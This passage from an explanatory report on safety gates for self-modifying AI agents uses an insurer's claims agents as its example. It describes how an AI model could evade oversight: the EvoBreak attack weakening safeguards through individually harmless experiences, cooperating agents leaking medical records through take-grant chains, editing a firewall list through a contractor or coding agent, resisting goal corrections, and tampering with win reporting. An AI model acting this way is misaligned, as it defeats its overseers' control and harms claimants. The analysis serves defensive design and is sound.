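For prompts and most tools, the insurer has only tests, and these give weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose a new prompt makes Records leak a diagnosis in one task out of 1,000. The chance that it passes 500 independent tests is

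0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

The insurer would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the leak at least once. Repeated proposals increase the risk of missing a problem. If each of 20 bad candidates has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Limiting the number of attempts and using fresh tests would help, but a gate that relies on tests alone will eventually let a bad change through.

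The insurer can reduce its dependence on these tests by moving as much of each rule as possible out of the prompts. If R2 exists only as an instruction to Outreach, every new prompt needs thousands of tests. If the firewall enforces R2 as an access policy, Outreach can change its prompt freely, and the gate needs to run the comparison only when somebody proposes to change the policy. R1 benefits less, because someone still has to label the data correctly. A gate that examines one candidate at a time can still miss harm that arises only when several accepted changes interact.

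## Why can changes that are safe one by one be unsafe together?

Suppose an agent's prompt lists the people in an authorised group, and its memory lists the bank accounts the group may use. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds a new account to the list. Each update is safe alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account, although nobody decided that he should have it.

The example comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*. A little arithmetic shows why a reviewer would miss the problem. A group of m people and a list of n accounts make mn pairs of person and account. Adding one person creates n new pairs, and adding one account creates m. Adding both creates

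(m + 1)(n + 1) − mn = m + n + 1.

The extra pair is Bob with the new account, and it appears in neither update when someone reviews them separately.

An admission gate that checks the whole candidate version should catch an unsafe combination, because it examines the second update with the first already in place. But the insurer might test each update separately against the same old version and then adopt both. Testing again after combining them would fix that. The insurer might also test the combined version only on tasks that never use both updates at once, which is much harder to fix.

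### Testing pairs and triples of updates

Zhang and colleagues looked for such failures in an agent running on Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model. They used published self-improvement methods to update the agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools, with no attacker involved, and then combined updates to different components. In each case, they tested one request with neither of two updates, only the first, only the second, and both.

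A pair of updates was eligible only if the original agent was safe and, with either update alone, the agent stayed safe and could still do its task. The researchers counted a failure if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates and the record of its actions showed that the combination caused the violation. For three updates, the agent had to be safe and able to do its task in all seven smaller configurations (no updates, each update alone, and each pair).

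| Benchmark | Pairs tried | Eligible pairs | Unsafe pairs | Eligible triples | Unsafe triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 600 | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | 9 | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

The 18 unsafe triples matter because an insurer that tested every pair of updates would still have approved them.

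The rates differ mostly because of how the researchers built the cases. On AgentDojo, all 60 requests were variants of one task, calculating a refund, and every pair combined the same new tool with one of ten other updates. The 22 failures may therefore have only a few distinct causes. Agent Security Bench covered 47 tasks in ten roles, from law to aerospace. The researchers first discarded 61 of its 235 packages of updates because at least one update, tried alone, failed to complete the task or used a newly added sensitive tool. They also left out four tasks whose wording might have authorised that tool. After this filtering, it isn't surprising that few cases failed. Agent-SafetyBench had too few eligible cases for a meaningful rate.

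Zhang and colleagues say they weren't trying to estimate how common these failures are in deployed systems. Their study shows that the failures happen in ordinary self-improvement, but an insurer can't use 14% or 1.5% as a forecast for its own agents.

Updates to a single component can also be unsafe together. Chen and colleagues describe EvoBreak, an attack that leads an agent to collect experiences that are each harmless alone but weaken its safeguards when used together. A filter that checks each experience separately would not detect the attack.

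### Why nobody can test every combination

Suppose an agent has three components, with ten prompts, ten memories and ten tools. Zhang and colleagues count the combinations that take at most one item from each component and at least two items in all:

- Pairs: 3 × 10 × 10 = 300
- Triples: 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000

That makes 1,300. If the agent saves one more memory, the new memory can go with any of the ten prompts or none, and with any of the ten tools or none. Leaving out the case with neither, this adds

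11 × 11 − 1 = 120

combinations to test. With 100 items in each component, there would be 1,030,000 combinations, and each new item would add 10,200. Even these figures are low, because they ignore combinations of several memories or several tools. Thirty items have more than a billion possible subsets.

Testing each combination once isn't enough either, because the memory affects the agent only if the agent retrieves it, and the tool only if the agent calls it. A bad pair can remain in the system for months before the agent handles a claim that needs both.

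### A monitor for combinations

Since testing every combination in advance is impractical, Zhang and colleagues check combinations when the agent uses them. They record possible interactions in a hypergraph, a graph whose links can each join more than two points. Each point is one version of a prompt, memory, skill or tool, and each link joins versions that have worked together or might.

1. When an update arrives, the system looks at existing links near the changed item, up to three steps away.
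2. It uses these to propose new groups that include the changed item. A small language model discards the implausible ones.
3. While the agent works, the monitor notes which items are influencing the current decision.
4. Once every item in a group is active, the monitor checks the next action before it takes effect, and blocks it if it is unsafe.

In Bob's case, the monitor would check the action when the prompt with Bob's name and the memory with the new account were both in use.

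The researchers compared this with three other methods on the 43 unsafe pairs. SHE retests the whole harness after an update, and HarnessLens tests only the behaviour that the update seems likely to affect.

| Method | Failures left (of 43) | Actions checked while running | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 43 | None | None |
| Check every action | 1 | 100% | 81–140 seconds |
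| SHE | 12 | None | 77–138 seconds |
| HarnessLens | 14 | None | 17–34 seconds |
| Hypergraph monitor | 3 | 20.1–33.6% | 20–33 seconds |

With the hypergraph monitor, at most 1.27% of eligible pairs still failed on any benchmark, and the agent completed about as many tasks as when every action was checked. The SHE result also shows that testing the whole system won't catch a bad combination if the tests don't trigger it.

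The monitor decided whether an action was safe using the same criterion that the benchmark used to score the agent. So the experiment shows that the monitor checks at the right moments, but not that an insurer could write a check that recognises a leaked diagnosis. The monitor also never checks a group that it failed to propose. Extending the monitor's search from three steps away to four raised the share of actions checked on AgentDojo from 33.6% to 47.6% but left the number of failures unchanged.

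Combined changes are a problem mainly for rules that depend on the agents' prompts, memories or tools. R1 is such a rule if agents have to recognise medical data themselves. The firewall enforces R2 from outside, so R2 doesn't depend on the agents in this way.

### When two harmless abilities make a harmful one

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives the formal reason that safe parts can make an unsafe whole. Under each rule in its model, a system with all the abilities in a set S also gets those in a set T. The closure cl(A) is the set of all the abilities a system can reach by starting with those in A and applying the rules until they add nothing new. A system is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

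Three abilities are enough for a counterexample. Let u₁ be reading medical files, u₂ writing to outsiders, and f leaking a file, with the single rule that u₁ and u₂ together give f. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

The problem arises because the rule requires more than one ability at once. If every rule needed only one ability, then cl(A ∪ B) would equal cl(A) ∪ cl(B), and combining safe systems would always be safe. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new. Of 900 recorded runs of agents with several tools, 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more abilities at once, so such steps are common, although most are presumably harmless.

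If the rules are written down, a program can check a combination quickly. It counts how many required abilities are still missing for each rule, and applies the rule when the count reaches zero. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the rule set, so the insurer could repeat the check whenever an agent gains a tool. But the check will miss any leak that depends on a rule nobody wrote down.

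Could the insurer instead list every minimal unsafe combination once, and then just look for those? There can be far too many. If a leak takes 20 steps and two different tools can do each step, there are more than a million such combinations. (Spera also claims that it is computationally hard to tell whether one given combination is minimal. This looks like a mistake, since a program can compute the closure of the combination, and then of each version with one member removed.)

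Military networks had a similar problem: computers that had each passed their own security assessment could be unsafe once connected. Suppose one computer may hold top-secret and secret data, a second may hold secret and confidential data, and a cable connects them at the secret level. An attacker who defeats both can move top-secret data down to the confidential level. Neither computer was approved to keep those two levels apart, which would have required a stronger machine. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) gives a fast algorithm for finding such paths, but someone has to run it on the whole network.

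### No algorithm can decide every case

Spera's method works with a fixed list of abilities. But the insurer's agents can create helpers, which can receive permissions and create more helpers, so the number of combinations has no limit. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can decide, for every access-control system of this kind, whether a permission can leak.

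A system's access rights can be described by a table. Each row is a subject, such as an agent, and each column is an object, such as a file or another agent. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. The system changes the table through commands. A command checks that certain rights are present and then makes a few changes, such as adding or deleting a right or creating a subject. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give another agent the right to read it.

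A right r leaks if some sequence of commands puts it into a cell that didn't contain it. (An owner can always give a right away, so we remove trusted subjects before checking for leaks.) It is easy to see what one command can do, but hard to predict what thousands of them can do in an unknown order.

The proof shows that such a table can imitate any Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, and is always in one of a fixed set of internal states. The imitation works as follows:

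1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject. The first subject owns the second, the second owns the third, and so on, which records their order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that its subject has over itself.
3. The machine's internal state becomes another such right, which belongs to the subject for the cell that the machine is reading.
4. Each instruction of the machine becomes a command that checks for the right state and symbol, deletes them and enters the new ones.
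5. If the machine moves past the last cell, a command creates another subject.

Suppose the tape contains W, X, Y, Z, and the machine is in state q at the second cell. Its instruction is to replace X with Y, move left and change to state p. The rights that the subjects have over themselves then change like this:

| | Subject 1 | Subject 2 | Subject 3 | Subject 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | W | X, q | Y | Z |
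| After | W, p | Y | Y | Z |

The machine's final state is also a right, and it appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore always predict whether a Turing machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can do that. Harrison and colleagues add that even for some single, fixed systems, no algorithm can predict leaks from every possible starting table.

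Restricting what commands can do doesn't always make the question easy to answer. According to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, it stays undecidable if commands can only add things, not delete them. If commands can't create anything, an algorithm exists, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a method for such problems that is fast in every case. An algorithm also exists if each command makes only one change, but Harrison and colleagues call this case unrealistic because such a system can't create a file and record its owner in the same command. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the 1976 paper's proof of how hard this case is.

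Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove similar limits for language-model agents that can run programs. An agent could run a harmless program first and then, if that program ever finishes, run a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is dangerous requires predicting whether the first program finishes, which no algorithm can do for every program. They also show that no filter can block all programs that behave like a given dangerous one without also blocking others. With fixed limits on time and memory, the question becomes decidable, but it is again PSPACE-complete.

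The theorems prove less than the title suggests. They don't rule out a filter that blocks too much, or proofs about particular agents. They also define danger by what a program computes, whereas the insurer's firewall can refuse a program's connection to a₃ without predicting or understanding the program.

### Choosing rules that a program can check

Harrison and colleagues didn't think their theorem should discourage anyone. They compare it with the result that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous. Designers can still prove that the grammar of a particular programming language is unambiguous. Likewise, the insurer needs an algorithm only for its own access-control system, and it can choose a system that makes the question easy to answer.

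Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, presented such a system in the same year. They warned that simple protection operations may "interact in extremely complex ways", and so chose operations whose interactions they could analyse. The result is the take-grant model, which has four rules:

- Take: an agent with a "take" right over another can copy any right the other has.
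- Grant: an agent with a "grant" right over another can give it any right it has itself.
- Create: an agent can create a new agent or file and have any rights over it.
- Remove: an agent can give up its own rights over something.

Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets out when a right can spread. If everything in the system is an active agent, one agent can get another's right exactly when a chain of take and grant rights connects the two, whichever way those rights point.

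One half of this is easy to prove. An island is a set of agents connected by such chains. Agents can take and grant rights only within their own island, and they can only pass on connections that the island already has, so they can't connect it to another island. A new agent starts on its creator's island. So islands never merge, however many agents there are, and a right stays on the islands where it started.

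The other half is more surprising, because it means that a permission can work backwards. Suppose Supervisor can read the medical archive and has a take right over Outreach. This seems to let rights flow only from Outreach to Supervisor. But if the two cooperate, they can do the following:

1. Outreach creates a helper and has take and grant rights over it.
2. Supervisor takes the grant right over the helper from Outreach.
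3. Supervisor grants the helper access to the medical archive.
4. Outreach takes that access from the helper.

Outreach can now read the archive. An insurer that approved each permission separately could easily miss this, but a program that looks for chains finds it at once. The test takes time proportional to the system's size, so a gate could run it on every proposed permission. Passive objects such as files make the condition more complicated but no slower to check.

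The test assumes that all agents cooperate, which is sensible for the insurer because agents running on the same model may fall for the same attack. Snyder also shows how to calculate the smallest number of agents needed to pass on a right. The insurer could use that number to find permissions that could leak if only one or two agents misbehaved.

The rules that make this speed possible are crude. An agent with a grant right can pass on any right it has, and the insurer can't limit this to one claim or require a person's approval. A fixed effect ceiling is also easy to analyse, and it suits the insurer better. Both designs control only permissions, so neither ensures noninterference.

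### When old and new versions run together

The insurer can approve a change correctly and still break a rule while introducing it. Suppose that in the old version, Assessor removes medical details from its notes and Supervisor forwards them to Outreach. In the new version, Assessor sends its full notes to Supervisor, which needs the details to plan the work, and Supervisor removes them before forwarding. Both versions keep R1, but if the insurer updates one agent before the other, the system will run in one of two mixed states: the new Assessor with the old Supervisor, or the old Assessor with the new Supervisor.

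| Assessor | Supervisor | What Outreach receives |
|---|---|---|
| Old: removes details | Old: forwards notes | No medical details |
| New: sends full notes | New: removes details | No medical details |
| Old: removes details | New: removes details | No medical details |
| New: sends full notes | Old: forwards notes | Medical details |

The insurer can avoid the leak by updating Supervisor first. Updating both at the same instant would also work here, but going back to the old version later could cause a leak. A full note from the new Assessor might still be in the queue, and the old Supervisor would forward it with the medical details.

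Network engineers have the same problem when they change the settings of many switches. *Abstractions for Network Update* (Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a university that wants to let students and staff log in remotely but block guests and unknown users. An entry switch sends each kind of traffic to one of three filters.

| Traffic | Old settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
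| Unknown users | Filter 1, blocks logins | Filter 1, blocks logins |
| Guests | Filter 1, blocks logins | Filter 2, blocks logins |
| Students | Filter 2, allows logins | Filter 3, allows logins |
| Staff | Filter 3, allows logins | Filter 3, allows logins |

If the engineers change the entry switch first, guests reach filter 2 while it still allows logins. If they change filter 2 first, they lock out the students. The safe order is to move the students to filter 3, wait until filter 2 has handled the traffic already on its way, make filter 2 block logins, and then move the guests there. Some changes, such as swapping the roles of filters 1 and 3, have no safe order.

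Reitblatt and colleagues' remedy is to make sure that the switches handle each packet of data entirely under the old settings or entirely under the new ones. First they install the new settings alongside the old on the inner switches, where they apply only to packets stamped "version 2". No packet has that stamp yet, so nothing changes. Then they set the entry switches to stamp all new packets "version 2". The old settings stay until the last old packet has left the network.

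This preserves any rule about the path of a single packet, provided both versions keep it. Let P be the set of paths that the rule allows. Every path during the update is one that the old or the new settings could have produced on their own, so

paths during the update ⊆ old paths ∪ new paths ⊆ P.

The engineers don't need to specify which rules they care about, because the method preserves all rules of this kind. Reitblatt and colleagues checked the main theorems in the proof assistant Coq. They also proved the converse, that any update method that preserves all such rules must handle each packet with only one version.

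The insurer could treat claims like packets. It would run the new team of agents alongside the old one, and Intake's software would stamp new claims "version 2". Each team would work only on claims stamped with its own version, and the agents must not be able to change the stamp. A full note from the new Assessor would then always go to the new Supervisor.

Claims differ from packets in ways that weaken the guarantee:

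- **Shared memory.** A packet leaves nothing behind, but an agent may save what it learned. If the new Assessor saves a full note in a memory that both teams use, the old Supervisor may read it while working on another claim. Each team needs its own memory, or labels on shared items that both teams respect.
- **Rules about several claims, or about time.** The theorem covers neither. If each team separately limits a person to 20 approvals a day, that person could give 40 during the change. The two teams need one shared count, and one alarm queue.
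- **Urgent repairs.** The theorem assumes that the old version keeps the rule. If the insurer is replacing it because it leaks, the old team has to stop at once, even if that delays claims.

It can also be hard to know when to shut the old version down. Sukapuram and Barua point out in *Enhanced Algorithms for Consistent Network Updates* that the two-phase method doesn't specify how to detect that the last old packet has left, or how to recover an update. The insurer would also have to wait much longer, because an injury claim can stay open for years, while a packet crosses a network in a fraction of a second. It could instead set a closing date for the old agents and restart the remaining claims under the new version from their original documents. It would have to carry over the record of payments already made, or the new team might pay some claimants twice.

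## Can a system prove that its successor will keep the rules?

An admission gate checks changes from outside. A system that rewrites itself could instead check its own changes by proving that its next version will be at least as good as the current one.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a design for a computer that works this way. Its first program has two parts, one that does the ordinary work and one that searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms, which are statements the machine takes as given. They describe the hardware, the rewards, what is known about the environment, the machine's own code, and its goal. The goal is a utility function u, such as the expected sum of all future rewards.

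1. The searcher looks for a rewrite, together with a proof that making it now leads to a higher u than leaving the code alone.
2. When it finds such a pair, the machine carries out the rewrite.
3. The new code takes over. It may differ from the old code in every part, including the proof searcher.

Leaving the code alone includes the option of searching for something better, so the machine doesn't settle for the first small gain.

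This protects the goal, because the machine accepts a rewrite only if it looks good by the criterion in force at the time. A rule that isn't part of u has no protection. Suppose the insurer's u counts settled claims and subtracts k for every leaked medical record. A rewrite that settles 300 more claims and leaks one record then counts as an improvement whenever k is below 300, so R1 is only a penalty that enough settled claims can outweigh. If k is larger than any possible gain, the machine may do best by never sending a letter, since any letter carries a small risk of a leak.

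The proofs also cover only what the axioms describe. If the hardware axioms leave out a cache that Records and Outreach share, the machine can correctly prove from those axioms that a rewrite leaks nothing, but the rewrite can still leak through that cache.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove, and replies that without a proof humans couldn't do much either. That reply seems too quick, since people often adopt changes based on tests, as do today's self-improving coding agents. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, describes agents that use benchmark scores to choose edits to their own code, and reports that these scores are a poor guide to how well an agent will go on improving itself.

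### Löb's theorem

Suppose Outreach may send a letter only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms and rules S, that the letter is safe (contains no medical data). It now proposes to replace itself with Outreach 2, which finds proofs faster but uses the same S and obeys the same condition. Before handing over, Outreach has to prove that every letter from Outreach 2 will be safe. The obvious argument goes like this:

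1. Outreach 2 sends a letter only if it has proved in S that the letter is safe.
2. So for every letter it sends, "this letter is safe" has a proof in S.
3. So every letter it sends is safe.

The first two steps follow from the code, but the third also assumes that whatever S proves is true. Anyone who trusts the axioms will accept this assumption, but S can't prove it in general.

Prov(A) means "A has a proof in S". The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if S proves Prov(A) → A, then S also proves A. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) makes the point that a proof system cannot prove that its proofs of a statement would be correct unless it can already prove the statement.

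The theorem has a short proof. It applies to any S that can express basic arithmetic, because such a system can describe its own proofs and contain a sentence X that amounts to "if X has a proof, then A". Suppose S proves Prov(A) → A.

1. If X has a proof, S can confirm that it does. S has then proved both "if X has a proof, then A" and "X has a proof", so it can prove A. This gives Prov(X) → Prov(A).
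2. Together with the supposition, this gives Prov(X) → A.
3. But that is just what X says, so S has now proved X.
4. S can confirm that it has proved X, which gives Prov(X). By step 2, A follows.

This argument holds whether or not A is true. If S could prove Prov(A) → A for every A, it would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1 and "this letter is safe" for a letter that lists diagnoses.

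So Outreach can approve Outreach 2 on this ground only if it can already prove that every letter Outreach 2 will send is safe, which is the work it was trying to hand over. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, shows that the problem arises even when the new version is only an assistant that reports, "I have proved that this letter is safe." Outreach knows that the assistant reasons correctly within S, yet it can't act on the report without checking the proof line by line, even though it knows the check will succeed.

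An agent that accepts its successor because of good test results never runs into any of this, but it doesn't have a proof either.

### Ways round the obstacle, and what they cost

The simplest way is to have each successor reason in a slightly weaker logical system, since a strong system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But the system then gets weaker with every replacement. If Outreach starts 100 levels up and drops one level with each daily replacement, it has to stop replacing itself after 100 days.

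Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that "tile", meaning each can approve another of the same kind. They found two ways to build an endless chain of agents in which each can justify starting the next and none falls below a set strength. Weaver calls both methods clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor", which is probably unavoidable for the problem as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed it.

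Weaver's own approach adds a new notion to S. A statement is "assertible", written □A, if it has a perfect rational justification. The extended system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible:

Prov(A) → □A.

Weaver then widens the agent's permission so that □A allows any action that A would allow. The assistant's report is now enough, because "the assistant has proved that the letter is safe" leads to "it is assertible that the letter is safe", and Outreach may act on that. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the system has no general rule for inferring A from □A.

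That missing step is also the main drawback, because Outreach acts on something weaker than "the letter is safe" and can't derive that stronger claim by its own reasoning. It also can't assume that every statement involving □ is either true or false. Weaver proves that the extended system never proves a false statement of arithmetic assertible, but only if the original axioms are true. Consistency isn't enough, because for some consistent but false axioms the system proves □(0 = 1).

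So far, this covers only an assistant that reports to Outreach. A successor that acts by itself is a harder case, because Outreach has to approve all of the successor's future judgements at once. Weaver offers two answers to this problem.

One option is to keep the successor from acting. It could look for proofs while an old, unchanged component sends the letters. Weaver notes that for a machine that edits itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The drawback is that the component that acts never improves.

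The other answer lets successors act. The first agent may act if it can prove that the result will be "assertibly, assertibly, … the goal", with □ repeated κ₁ times. The next agent needs κ₂ repetitions, and so on, where

κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, κ₃ = κ₄ + 1, …

Approving a successor adds one □, and each agent has exactly one more than the next. If the κs were ordinary numbers, this would be the same as the countdown from 100. Weaver avoids that by never giving them a value. Ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite set of these equations, and a proof uses only finitely many of them, so no proof can derive a contradiction. But nobody can say how large κ₁ is, so it's hard to explain in ordinary terms what the first agent's permission guarantees.

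*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the rules for knowledge and belief so that Löb's argument no longer holds. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact proof with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

### A checker that doesn't need to trust the successor

An outside checker for a narrow property avoids the obstacle because it doesn't need to infer "it is true" from "the successor proved it". When an agent proposes a new list of addresses for R2, the checker examines only that list, so the result doesn't depend on how, or how well, the next version of Outreach reasons.

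People still have to trust the checker, but they can examine it themselves or verify it in a stronger system, because Löb's theorem only prevents a system from proving its own soundness. The same checker then evaluates each new proposal, so it never has to approve its own replacement.

This works only if the property concerns something the checker can inspect. If the rule were "Outreach 2 sends only letters that it has correctly judged to be safe", the checker would again have to verify the successor's judgement.

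The drawback is that the checker will reject some good changes. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no program that always reaches a verdict can accept all real improvements and nothing else. They construct a candidate that runs the checker on itself, then does badly if the checker would accept it and well if the checker would reject it, so either verdict is wrong. A checker that uses randomness and errs at most a third of the time is also impossible. Keeping the checker's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists.

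A gate can avoid wrong approvals by requiring a proof with every change, as the Gödel machine does. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate always misses infinitely many real improvements. Proving that a new version is better may require proving that the old version would never have finished running, and no fixed proof system can do that in every case where it is true. For a security rule, missing some improvements is acceptable if it prevents wrong approvals.

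The usual way to get definite verdicts about usefulness is to test with a time limit. The gate can then be exactly right about the test score, and the system can still get worse with every change. Moser and colleagues give a construction that fits a test of ten claims with a limit of one hour each:

| Version | Claims done within the hour | Claims done correctly but late | Claims never done | Test score | True score |
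|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 change | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| After 3 changes | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After 5 changes | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each change speeds up one claim and breaks another, and the test misses the loss because the broken claim was already over the limit. This can happen without an attacker or self-reference. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a much longer limit, but they leave open how fast a system could drift if it adapts to the schedule of the longer tests.

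### Would an agent want to change its goals?

An owner might worry less about what a system can prove if the system had no reason to change its rules. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems tend to preserve their goals, because a future self with the same goal is more likely to achieve it.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that whether this is true depends on how the agent evaluates its choices. In the paper's model, an agent chooses at every step both an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will have at the next step.

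| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Does it foresee how a self-change will alter its actions? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Makes no difference | Changes its goal to something always satisfied |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | No | Is indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Yes | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present goal |

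Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that sets its own utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose it would win nine of its next ten games without the command but only one with it, because its moves would no longer affect its utility. A hedonistic agent compares a utility of 9 without the command to 10 with it, and submits the command. A realistic agent counts wins in both cases, compares 9 with 1, and keeps playing with its utility unchanged.

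In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard had already argued that agents won't choose to modify their utility functions under some usual assumptions. Everitt and colleagues say that this proof shows only that at least one best policy leaves the agent unmodified. They prove that a realistic agent makes no harmful change under any best policy, even when it breaks ties arbitrarily.

The result covers the goal but not the information that feeds into it, so a realistic chess agent might still tamper with the program that reports who won. A realistic agent also preserves whatever goal it started with. If the insurer forgot to include R1, the agent has a reason to resist when the insurer tries to add it. For the same reason, an agent that is supposed to learn its goal over time may modify itself to stop learning.

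### Small mistakes that grow

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent always picks the best option. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) dropped that assumption in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* and found that the guarantee can fail.

Their agent may choose an option that falls short of the best by up to ε. It also discounts the future, so that utility one step later counts only γ times as much, with γ below 1. A loss of L that arrives t − 1 steps from now therefore counts as γ^(t−1) · L today. If that is no more than ε, the agent may accept a self-change that causes it. So the loss at step t can be as large as

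ε / γ^(t−1),

up to the most there is to lose, which is 1 / (1 − γ) when each step is worth at most 1.

If γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the agent can lose at most 100. The possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.03 at step 101 and 1.5 at step 501, and it reaches the full 100 before step 920. If γ = 0.9 instead, the agent can lose at most 10, and it can lose that much by step 67.

Other faults don't build up like this. If the agent always picks the option it judges best but is slightly wrong about people's values, the world or the right discount rate, the ability to modify itself doesn't make the worst case any worse. For example, an error of 0.01 per step in its values can lose at most 2 out of the 100.

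These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can change itself in any way and that nobody corrects it. Still, one should expect agents built on language models to make slightly wrong choices. Safeguards weakened in Shao and colleagues' experiments, but not because an agent had weighed up its goals. An insurer therefore can't assume that its agents will keep the rules just because they have no motive to break them.

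### Edits through somebody else

The insurer could remove every action that edits the rules. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) recommends this for an agent's core program but argues that it isn't enough, because the agent can create another agent that makes the edit. Hibbard considers such indirect routes too complex and subtle for a simple filter, so the designer also has to remove the agent's motive to make the edit.

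Even if Outreach cannot write to the firewall's list at the insurer, it could ask the IT contractor to add a₃ "for the repair prices", or hand the task to a coding agent that works under an administrator's account.

Hibbard is right about filters on the agent's own actions, because nobody can list every request that might eventually lead to an edit. A lock on the list itself works better because it blocks every writer without the right permission, whoever sent them, so creating a new agent doesn't get around it. People and accounts with permission can still edit the list, but the insurer can keep their number small and make them confirm each change through a separate channel.

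Designing an agent with no motive to modify itself is no easier. Hibbard's proof that an agent won't modify itself assumes that it maximises expected utility, evaluates its options by applying its own policy to the future, interacts with the world only through its official actions and observations, and never chooses at random. Hibbard explains how his own proposed design breaks all four assumptions, and suggests estimating and reducing the probability of failure instead of looking for a proof.

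### Keeping the system correctable

If proofs cover only narrow properties and motives are unreliable, mistakes will get through, and people will need to correct them. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that an agent's ability to learn from such corrections should be held fixed. They call an agent "teachable" if, after any permitted series of self-changes, it can still take in new human information, such as a correction or a revised rule, and apply it beyond the cases in which people gave it.

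An agent can lose this ability while it behaves perfectly well. Wang and colleagues describe three ways:

- It drops a concept that the correction needs. If its model of claims no longer distinguishes medical facts from other facts, "don't mention medical facts" can't teach it much.
- It gives corrections less weight when it learns. If ten successive edits each halve that weight, a correction ends up with about a thousandth of its original effect, while the agent keeps improving at its job.
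- It changes how it chooses among edits, and from then on rejects any that would make it easier to correct.

Selection could favour all three, because a correction often lowers the score that the system is trying to raise.

The theoretical basis comes from statistical learning. Suppose the insurer marks 50 letters as acceptable or not. If the agent's range of possible models is narrow, a model that fits all 50 has probably picked up the general rule. If the range is so wide that some model fits any marking of those 50 letters whatever, then a perfect fit says nothing reliable about letter 51. Learning theory measures the width of the range by its capacity K, and a guarantee that holds for every kind of data needs the number of corrections to be large compared with K. A self-modifying agent can change its range, so Wang and colleagues require one limit for every version it can reach:

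K(H) ≤ K_max for every range of models H that permitted self-changes can produce.

One proposal sets two gates for each change. The change must not make the agent less useful, and it must not push the agent's teachability below a set floor. To measure teachability, a tester could give the agent a fixed batch of corrections and see how much its behaviour changes on new cases. The agent must not be able to tamper with this gate or any other admission gate.

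The theory's weak point is that a system can lose the guarantee and still learn. Large neural networks can memorise random labels, yet they often generalise well from real ones, and companies correct language models with far fewer examples than the models could memorise.

Wang and colleagues present their experiment as an illustration, and it doesn't settle the matter. They trained a small classifier on artificial data, either stopping at a set limit or continuing well past it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the gap between loss on new data and loss on training data rose from 0.030 to 0.058 with longer training. The same batch of corrections then helped the longer-trained classifier slightly less, with a gain of 0.0044 rather than 0.0050. The reported spread around each gain was more than 0.003, so the difference could easily be chance. The experiment also only varied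 the length of training; the classifier didn't modify itself.

The proposal also works only if the corrections come from the right people. An agent that learns readily from its owner may learn just as readily from an attacker posing as the owner, so the insurer would have to protect the correction channel as carefully as the firewall.

How much teachability matters depends on where a rule is enforced. It hardly matters for R2, because the insurer can correct the firewall whether or not Outreach can learn. It matters more for R1 wherever an agent has to recognise medical facts in ordinary text, and for any rule the insurer hasn't thought of yet. Even then, if the insurer keeps old versions, it can replace an agent that no longer learns with an earlier one that did. The power to stop and replace agents is therefore more basic to protect than teachability, and it doesn't depend on what the agents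 can still learn.

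## Should the protected rules themselves ever change?

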